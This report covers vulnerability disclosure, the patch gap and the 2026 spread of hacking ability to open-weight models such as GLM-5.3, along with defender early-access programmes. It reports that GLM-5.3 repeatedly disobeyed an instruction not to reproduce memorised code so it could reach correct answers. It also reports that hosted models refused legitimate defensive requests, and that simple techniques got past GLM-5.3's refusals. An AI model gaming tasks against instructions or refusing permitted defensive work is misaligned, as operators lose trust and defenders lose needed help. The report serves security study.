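# How society and individuals can respond to widely available AI with advanced hacking abilities

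## How software flaws are found, disclosed and fixed

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do things its owner did not permit. An exploit is a program or an input that uses a vulnerability to do something such as read files or run commands. Large programs routinely contain vulnerabilities. To fix one, someone has to find it and tell the software's maker, the maker has to write a change that removes it (a patch), and everyone who runs the software has to install the patch. Finding vulnerabilities took rare skill for decades, but AI models have made it easy, and since August 2026 anyone has been able to download models that find flaws and turn them into working attacks.

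An invented example shows the older pace at which flaws were found, disclosed and fixed. Millrace is a web server, a program that sends web pages to browsers. It is open-source, so anyone may read and reuse its code. A handful of maintainers, mostly unpaid, look after it.

### Four years in the code

In March 2019 a Millrace programmer adds a feature and leaves out a check. An oddly formed request can now make the server send files that the site's owner meant to keep private. The tests don't cover such requests, so they pass, and thousands of websites install the new version. Nobody corrects the mistake until the summer of 2023.

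That is an ordinary length of time. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from eleven open-source projects and estimated the time between the change that introduced each flaw and the change that removed it. For the Apache web server, the mean was 1,900 days and the median about 1,576 days (a little over four years). The average across all the flaws was around four years. It was about two years for Chromium, the code underneath the Chrome browser, and about seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The researchers estimated most of the introduction dates by tracing the corrected lines back through each project's history. A single estimate can easily be off by two years, so only the averages are reliable. The sample also excludes flaws that nobody has found yet.

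The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a flaw's age makes little difference to its chance of discovery. With a mean lifetime of four years, a flaw has about a 22% chance of removal in any given year (1 − e^(−1/4)), whether a programmer wrote it last month or ten years ago. Old code that many people have used without trouble may still be full of flaws.

### Someone finds it

In May 2023 someone notices the missing check in Millrace. The flaw is now a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix available yet.

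Up to this point an attacker and a defender do the same work, so a model that does it well for one can do it well for the other. Each reads the code, finds an assumption that the programmer got wrong, writes a request that violates it and tests the request on a private copy of the server. The defender can't easily skip the test, because maintainers receive many reports and have little reason to believe one without a demonstration.

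A criminal or an intelligence agency that found a flaw would keep it secret. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied more than 200 such flaws and found that they stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, as SiliconANGLE (2017) reported. Writing a working exploit took about 22 days. After a year, other people had discovered only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile, according to Federal Times. These numbers come from one private collection and a time when few people were able to look for flaws. If thousands of people can use the same model to search the same code, two of them should find the same flaw more often, though nobody can work out from RAND's data how much more often.

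### Report and embargo

Luckily for Millrace, the finder is a researcher who wants the flaw fixed, so she writes to the project's private security address and tells nobody else. This is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of the software first and publishing the flaw only when a fix is ready. The agreed period during which those who know of the flaw keep it secret is called an embargo. CERT/CC is a coordination centre that has handled such cases since 1988. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, which it published, reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know and when?

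The Apache Software Foundation, the body behind the Apache web server, sets out its procedure for handling reported flaws in *ASF Project Security for Committers*. The project team acknowledges the report, investigates it, and accepts or rejects it. If the team accepts the report, it requests a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program, this lets different parties be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. The team then agrees on a fix on a private mailing list and shows the researcher both the fix and a draft of the announcement.

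Software makers can delay fixing a flaw, so many people who find flaws set a deadline after which they will publish them. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, even if there is no patch, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, gives makers 90 days. If they fix the flaw in time, it gives users 30 more days to install the patch before it publishes the details. Willis (2025) restated that rule, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the 90-day deadline for flaws reported as late as 30 October 2026. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite Project Zero's count that 96.9% of the flaws it reported were fixed within the deadline, including extensions.

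During an embargo, outsiders learn about the flaw only if someone leaks it or finds it independently. CERT/CC warns that each additional party and each additional week makes a leak more likely. Some developers no longer rely on secrecy. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026) quotes a thread in which the developer Willy Tarreau recalls having predicted the end of embargoes.

### The fix becomes visible

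In late June the maintainers add the fix to Millrace's public source code, where anyone can see it, but they haven't yet released a new version. This starts the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its release to users.

Maintainers try to avoid drawing attention to the fix during this period. The Apache Software Foundation tells its projects not to mention security in the note that accompanies the change, and suggests hiding the fix in a general clean-up of the code. It acknowledges that outsiders may still recognize the fix, so it advises planning the next release without much delay. Keeping the patch private until the last moment shortens the exposure, but a sudden change just before a release also hints at a security fix.

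A skilled attacker who recognizes a disguised fix can skip most of the search for the flaw, because the changed lines show where it was. If the fix adds a missing check, it also shows what the old version failed to check.

Meanwhile the maintainers have to test. A hurried fix can break websites that depended on the old behaviour, or introduce a new flaw.

### Release

In early July Millrace publishes a new version with a short advisory. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning it has a published fix but is still present on systems that have not installed it. Under the Apache Software Foundation's rules, an announcement should contain just enough information for people to judge their own risk, and it normally leaves out the steps to reproduce the problem.

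Leaving details out of advisories used to delay attacks. Many began only after a researcher had published a working demonstration, because the advisory alone gave most attackers too little information. By 2025, Murphy and Stone doubted that this was still true. They describe a researcher who asked GPT-4, already an old model by then, to study the patches for a flaw in a remote-login library and got a working demonstration from it. One of the two had exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the history of the code.

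Other companies have built Millrace into routers, cameras and office software, and even after Millrace releases a fix, their customers must wait until each company passes it on. TechRadar's *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before* calls this wait the upstream patch gap.

### Installation

Once Millrace's maintainers release a fix, the people who run the software still have to install it. The installation delay is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given system, and it depends largely on who runs the software. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) notes that companies running software as an online service can often patch most customers quickly. Software that people run for themselves stays unpatched until its owner acts. Some household and industrial devices need a technician to install the fix,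 or have to be replaced.

The best measurements of patching cover flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as having been used in confirmed attacks. Organisations have the most reason to fix these flaws, yet the median time to patch one fully was 43 days in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The 13,000 organisations in the data had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%.

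*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) further breaks down the records supplied to Verizon by Qualys, a security company that sells patching tools. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held steady at nine days. But 28 days after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open, and 9% looked likely to stay open. Verizon's median differs partly because it measures the time to patch a flaw fully, which a few neglected machines can greatly lengthen. Abbasi blames the volume of flaws. Staff closed more than ever, but the number of instances they faced rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

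Attackers, by contrast, have become faster. The mean time from a patch's release to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates minus seven days for 2025. A negative figure means that attacks on average started before the patch existed. The mean covers only flaws that were attacked, so zero-days pull it down, and it does not describe the many flaws that nobody attacks. Kutscher, who works at Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, does not count 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused the breaches, and Verizon's data stop in October 2025, so defenders were already falling behind before the strongest models arrived.

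### The machines nobody remembers

Three years later, most websites run the new version of Millrace. A few machines still run the 2019 version, such as a test server whose administrator changed jobs and a camera whose manufacturer went bankrupt. Some of these machines run end-of-life software, for which the maker no longer issues fixes.

A single unpatched machine can be enough to let attackers in. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The American credit bureau Equifax received a government warning, alerted its staff and finished patching within days, but, as Murphy and Stone recount, it missed one application in an old part of its network. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the breach. Auditors had told the company years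 earlier to keep an accurate inventory of its systems.

Equifax could have installed a patch, but a patch is not always available. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL discovered in 2014, exposed secrets held in a server's memory. Owners of many affected devices had to wait weeks for the manufacturer's update, and they never received one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

Attackers and defenders use the same skill, but defenders have much more work to do. An attacker needs one flaw and one machine that still has it. A defender has to find the flaw too, then write a fix, test it, ship it and get it onto every machine, including those missing from the inventory. Murphy and Stone give a reason for eventual optimism, taken from earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe. If a program has a finite number of flaws, a defender who searches hard enough can find them all, after which further searching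 doesn't help the attacker. Each extra hour of searching helps the attacker more at low levels of effort, but the defender more at high levels. This argument is sound for a program that doesn't change, but real programs keep changing, and only defenders who put in the effort and install the fixes benefit.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much anyone can control an AI model's use depends on where it runs. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers. Users send it text and get text back, so the provider can watch for suspicious requests, limit them, close an account or withdraw the model. Users sometimes get past these controls with clever phrasing, but the provider can respond when it notices.

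Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, because its parameters, the numbers that training produced, are public. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) finds that the usual safeguards of monitoring, access controls and usage limits all fail when users run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall the model or control what happens to it, because others already have copies. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user with the parameters can undo that training for far less than the model cost to build. Investigators also have no provider records that might tie an attack to a user.

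Open-weight models also help defenders, because a hospital or a volunteer project can run one on its own code without asking permission or sending that code to another company. The best open-weight models trail the strongest hosted ones by some months, so restrictions on hosted models can delay the spread of a hacking skill but not prevent it.

### When finding is cheap

Vulnerability reports have already increased sharply. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before April. FIRST, an international association of security teams, expects about 66,000 new CVE entries over the year, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes the rise mostly to AI tools.

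All of these flaws have to go through the same steps as Millrace's, and most of those steps still move only as fast as people can work. In 2025 Murphy and Stone thought that writing fixes was not the bottleneck for most systems, since so many attacks succeeded long after a fix was ready. But they wrote before the numbers tripled, and a volunteer maintainer with a hundred unread reports might disagree. Which step becomes the bottleneck when flaws are easy to find, and who can speed it up?

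## GLM-5.3 and the spread of hacking ability to open-weight models

How quickly people need to fix flaws depends on what attackers can do, and attackers are least restricted when they use a model that nobody supervises. When a hosted model gains a hacking skill, its provider can limit who uses it, which gives defenders until an open-weight model gains the same skill to find and fix what they can. In mid-2026, government testers in Britain and the United States measured how long open-weight models take to catch up.

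### Four to seven months

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with the hosted models of American companies. The Chinese models were GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

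AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. At every difficulty level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

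AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, ending up about as far along as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it loses track of what it is doing in a long task.

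AISI concludes from the two kinds of test that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

These simulated networks have no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds in one might fail against a well-defended company. But AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. An attacker can alter an open model and build tools around it. Vulnerability researchers are learning to do this too, as Lawfare noted in an article on the Chinese model Kimi 2.5.

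The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could try V4-Pro on about 70 networks. That helps a great deal if the attacker doesn't care which company's network they break into, though it doesn't help with a step that the model never manages.

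### The American comparison

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. It judged the model to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but only about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

The two institutes then jointly assessed Kimi K3, a larger open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. The model tries to turn each flaw into an exploit and gets credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution,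 which lets an attacker run any command on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for American models on ExploitBench, and the other figures come from the institutes.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
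| Steps reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 got through the whole simulated network once in ten tries, compared with six or seven times in ten for the best hosted models. CAISI plots Chinese and American models on a common scale, and the Chinese line has risen since early 2025 but stayed below the American one.

For a criminal with an ordinary account, the gap is narrower than it looks in the table. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

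The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's exploits may be weak because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. An American official had accused Moonshot of doing this. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few good exploits. If that is right, Kimi K3 lacked training on exploits more than general ability, and a company willing to provide that training could catch up quickly.

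### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai thought the model was good enough at finding and exploiting flaws to justify holding back the weights for two weeks, during which only selected security partners could use it. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

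Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters. Only the trained refusals remain in a downloaded copy. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past these refusals between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a rival product. But Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, also ran 13 attack scenarios, and GLM-5.3 refused none of them.

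GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 tests at least once, moving from machine to machine in simulated networks and repairing its own scripts when they failed. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

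Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known vulnerabilities, which is higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. The company also reports that the model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

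Test scores may overstate GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. A model that remembers the original can spot a change without understanding why it is a flaw. This doesn't work for flaws that have been in the code from the start, because there is no correct version to remember. Irregular had seen the same thing in hosted models, so memory may inflate their scores too, and results on real projects are better evidence than the test.

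Estimates differ on how close GLM-5.3 comes to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected defenders because it could build complete exploits by itself. Fasano and colleagues put the two models in the same class. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, combines results into one index. On that index, GLM-5.3 scores where the best hosted models stood six or seven months before August, in January or February, which was before Mythos. These findings can both be right, because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 heavily on finding and exploiting flaws, and its weaker results on other security and coding tests would lower an average. GLM-5.3 is probably near Mythos at writing an exploit and further behind at running a long attack.

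### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot took more care with its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October with a promise to release the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had seen the model's hacking ability rise steadily during the later stages of training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

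It also trained a version without the cuts to compare with the released one. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each version got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to reach arbitrary code execution. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The cuts lowered the model's success rate from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3, released in the summer, had scored 33.3% on the same test. Writing an exploit mostly requires detailed knowledge of how programs work, which a company can't remove from a model it sells for programming.

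The cuts lowered Kimi's rank. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot scored a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the cuts. As released, it gives an attacker nothing on this test that V4.1-Flash doesn't already offer. The cuts seem to have left its ordinary skills mostly intact, since it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming test.

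Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). That frontier includes hosted models, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. The rule stops Moonshot from being the first to release a new level of hacking ability, but it sets no fixed limit because the frontier moves. A company can follow the rule and still release a better hacking model every few months.

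In October, China's government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. If officials applied these rules to published weights, the rules could slow the releases that have narrowed the gap.

### The forecasts of April

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, collected predictions made when Anthropic announced Mythos about what would happen if such a model got out. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that such abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes another AI newsletter, said on 9 April that Mythos would give attackers zero-days for nearly all the world's software, and that the result "would be chaos". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said on 10 April that if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, "it would be an actual disaster".

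Lambert was sceptical from the start, though in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* he allowed that the danger to computer systems was more tangible than the dangers people had once seen in GPT-4. In the autumn, when GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for more than a month, he saw little public evidence that much had changed and concluded that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have been more or less "fine".

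A wave of critical flaws followed, including PHP2Shell, and became known as "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he still largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive change in how everyone works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability, and observed that the chaos had so far been confined to those who run large digital products.

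Anthropic was right that the ability would spread, which took less than five months. The second half of its forecast is hard to judge because "could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome. Mowshowitz was right about the supply of flaws but, as of late October, mostly wrong about the chaos, since nothing had happened that most people would call a disaster.

A quiet September is poor evidence that Lambert was right, because he was talking about a release in April, before defenders had a head start. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders with early access to Mythos had spent months searching critical software, and Fasano and colleagues say that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The quiet may even be evidence that the head start worked, though that depends on how many of those vulnerabilities anyone had fixed. If Barry's index is right, GLM-5.3 also wasn't quite as capable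 as Mythos.

A month or so is also a short time to look for damage. Equifax took 76 days to notice that attackers had its records, and spies who steal documents try to avoid ever being noticed.

Lambert's better argument is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. His example comes from *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, in which Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. The exploit Lambert describes could steal files from anyone who visited a particular web page. But a criminal would still have to lure people to the page, find something worth stealing and turn it into money, and the model's skill with browser code doesn't help much with any of that. The April forecasts were too quick to equate the ability to break in with actual damage. The other steps of an attack take time and people, which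 slows attackers down, but AI can help with them too.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 within days by warning about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills. OpenAI earns its money from hosted models, while Z.ai and Moonshot want people to adopt their open-weight models.

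### What the incidents can show

After a break-in, investigators may find altered accounts, malicious programs and records of network traffic. These usually don't reveal whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one. The provider of a hosted model may have a transcript, but there is no such record when attackers run an open model themselves. A count of incidents by model will therefore overstate the share of hosted models and of careless criminals, and a low count for open models is only weak evidence that attackers rarely use them.

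The known cases show that AI lets one person do the work of several. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes an attack called JadePuffer, in which a single hacker used AI agents to write exploit code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. One agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds. In another case, a lone attacker finished in 72 hours work that would normally have taken weeks.

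Some of the attacks were also badly made. The JadePuffer victim may have received a bitcoin address that the AI had made up, and the attacker had scrambled the data irreversibly. An extortionist who can't collect ransoms or restore data won't make money for long. Other attackers left their prompts in the malware, which is one of the few ways outsiders learn that a model was involved.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require considerable expertise and computing power. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks that fear of exposure had kept many attackers away from the best hosted models, and that GLM-5.2 removed that fear. He says it runs on eight data-centre chips, which an organised gang can afford but a teenager can't. Walton and Saxe may therefore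 have different criminals in mind. Walton is also describing hackers whom an analyst can observe, and few of them will be people who run a private model to avoid observation.

The obstacles Walton names are shrinking. Underground markets now sell custom models, hacking services and hosted models with their refusals disabled, so buyers don't need their own chips or expertise.

Some measures don't require identifying the model an attacker used, such as the number of flaws attackers exploit, the time between a fix and the first attack, or the money victims lose. A jump in these after August 2026 would be some evidence that open-weight models were helping attackers. It would still be hard to attribute to them, because hosted models were also improving and the surge in newly published flaws had begun by June, two months before GLM-5.3. The number of published flaws also doesn't measure harm, since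 defenders found many of them first. Stronger evidence would be that groups that had always relied on stolen passwords and old exploits had begun using zero-days of their own.

### Defenders use them too

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond with hosted models. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that these models failed them, so they switched to GLM-5.2 and fended off the attack.

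Refusals of this kind are hard to avoid because an attacker might ask the same questions as a defender. In the middle of a break-in, a defender pastes in malicious code and asks what it does and how far the intruder could get with it. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests even when no attack was under way, including a request to scan a program called OpenWorker.

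Besides privacy, open models appeal to defenders because no provider can withdraw one halfway through a job. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have these tools, not just the few organisations that a hosted provider selects. Moonshot makes a similar case for old software that rarely gets a security review. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of abilities that attackers can use. Hugging Face is an interested party, but the argument is right about defenders who would otherwise have no capable model.

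*When Guardrails Go Wrong* presents the July break-in as a clear example of open models making defence easier. It shows something narrower, which is that the defenders needed a model that would answer, even if it wasn't the best available. They managed with GLM-5.2, which on average completed only a third of the steps in AISI's simulated network. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest hacking models to organisations that register, which would have met the same need. But a hospital that has just found an intruder on a Saturday night can't wait for its application to be approved.

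It makes sense, then, for an organisation to choose and test an open model before it needs one. The test should check whether the model follows instructions. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to get the right answers. The firm recommends checking how reliably a model keeps to its restrictions before giving it wider access. Hugging Face advises against letting agents run entirely by themselves, and prefers a fixed list of permitted actions with a person approving certain steps.

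## Project Glasswing and Daybreak: giving defenders the models first

A company that trains a model with better hacking abilities can let defenders use it to find and fix flaws in their software in the months before open-weight models catch up. Early-access programmes give selected defenders a capable model before the public gets it, or with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's programme is Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber, which determines who may use its more permissive models.

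Both companies expected the advantage to be temporary. OpenAI's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), described "a limited window of time to get it right". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a piece titled *The Defender's Window* in August. How much defenders gain depends on how many flaws they can fix before the advantage ends.

### Choosing which defenders go first

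The general strategy, differential access, is older than either programme. AI companies used to decide whether to allow a hacking skill mainly by asking how criminals might misuse it. But a ban stops law-abiding defenders from using the skill without stopping an intelligence agency that builds or steals a model, or a criminal who downloads one. Defenders may then have worse tools than the people attacking them. Advocates of differential access therefore want developers to also ask which defenders could use each skill safely, and how many other people depend on those defenders.

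The answer determines how strict the developer should be. It can release a model with modest skills to everyone, and even pay some defenders to adopt it. For a riskier model, it would check who its customers are, limit what each of them can do and watch for misuse. If a model can do what only state hackers could do before, the developer might limit access to a few thoroughly vetted organisations, or to itself and the government. Those with access could test other people's systems for them, so a hospital without access could still learn how an attacker would get in.

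Advocates of early access judge defenders by how well they can handle a powerful tool and how much damage a break-in would do. A large cloud provider rates highly on both. A small water utility matters a great deal to its town but may have no security staff, so it would do better with a contractor or a finished product than with the model itself. An independent researcher protects little directly, but finding one serious flaw in a popular software library helps everyone who uses it.

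Strict vetting keeps out some attackers but slows down all defenders, who have to fill in forms and wait. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed mainly about how strict the vetting should be.

### Fifty organisations, then two hundred

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a small group. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners on 7 April: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

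The partners were to search their own code and the open-source code they rely on, examine compiled programs without the source, and run test attacks on their own systems. Anthropic had already used the model this way for several weeks. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

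In May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a total of more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, most of them in the partners' own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the partners' flaws had fixes, but Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model.

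On 2 June, Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly got access too.

### From 37,966 findings to 629 fixes

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. The most detailed numbers come from that work, and Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard, last updated on 2 November. They exclude what the partners found in their own code.

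| Count | Findings | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produced, before any check |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Suspected flaws that an outside security firm reviewed and judged real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings that Anthropic or a firm sent to maintainers, with or without an outside check |
| Fixed | 629 | Reported findings for which maintainers have since released a fix |

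Most of the drop from found to confirmed comes from findings that haven't been reviewed yet. The six firms that check findings for Anthropic had reviewed only 6,376 of them, and judged 94.2% of those real. That rate can't be assumed to hold for the 31,590 findings still waiting, because the firms take the ones that look most serious first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" findings also include bugs someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because no attacker could reach the faulty code.

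The reported findings include both confirmed and unchecked ones. An outside firm checked 1,862 of them, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Roughly 4,100 confirmed findings are therefore not among those reported. Some of these will be duplicates, and Anthropic attributes the backlog of confirmed but unsent bugs to a lack of capacity. If it sends more unchecked findings, the reported total could exceed the confirmed total.

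Whether a reported flaw gets fixed depends on the maintainers. They had responded to 3,635 reports and released fixes for 629, or 12% of the total. Many reports are recent, and some of the unchecked ones describe flaws that don't exist. The count also misses some fixes, because maintainers can release them unannounced. But it includes flaws whose patches have been released even if hardly anyone has installed them.

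### A dispute over the fixes

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has repeatedly criticized the low number of fixes. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, and calls the result "a staggering failure".

He takes that number from Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first an entry contains little more than a hash, a short code calculated from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the details haven't changed since it was posted.

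The ledger seems to lag behind the dashboard. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. The dashboard count rose by 208 in about two months, reaching 629 by November, so fixing hadn't stalled. Garrity also searched public records and found 442 CVE entries that he credits to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low. Even by the higher figure, fewer than 2% of everything the models found has been fixed.

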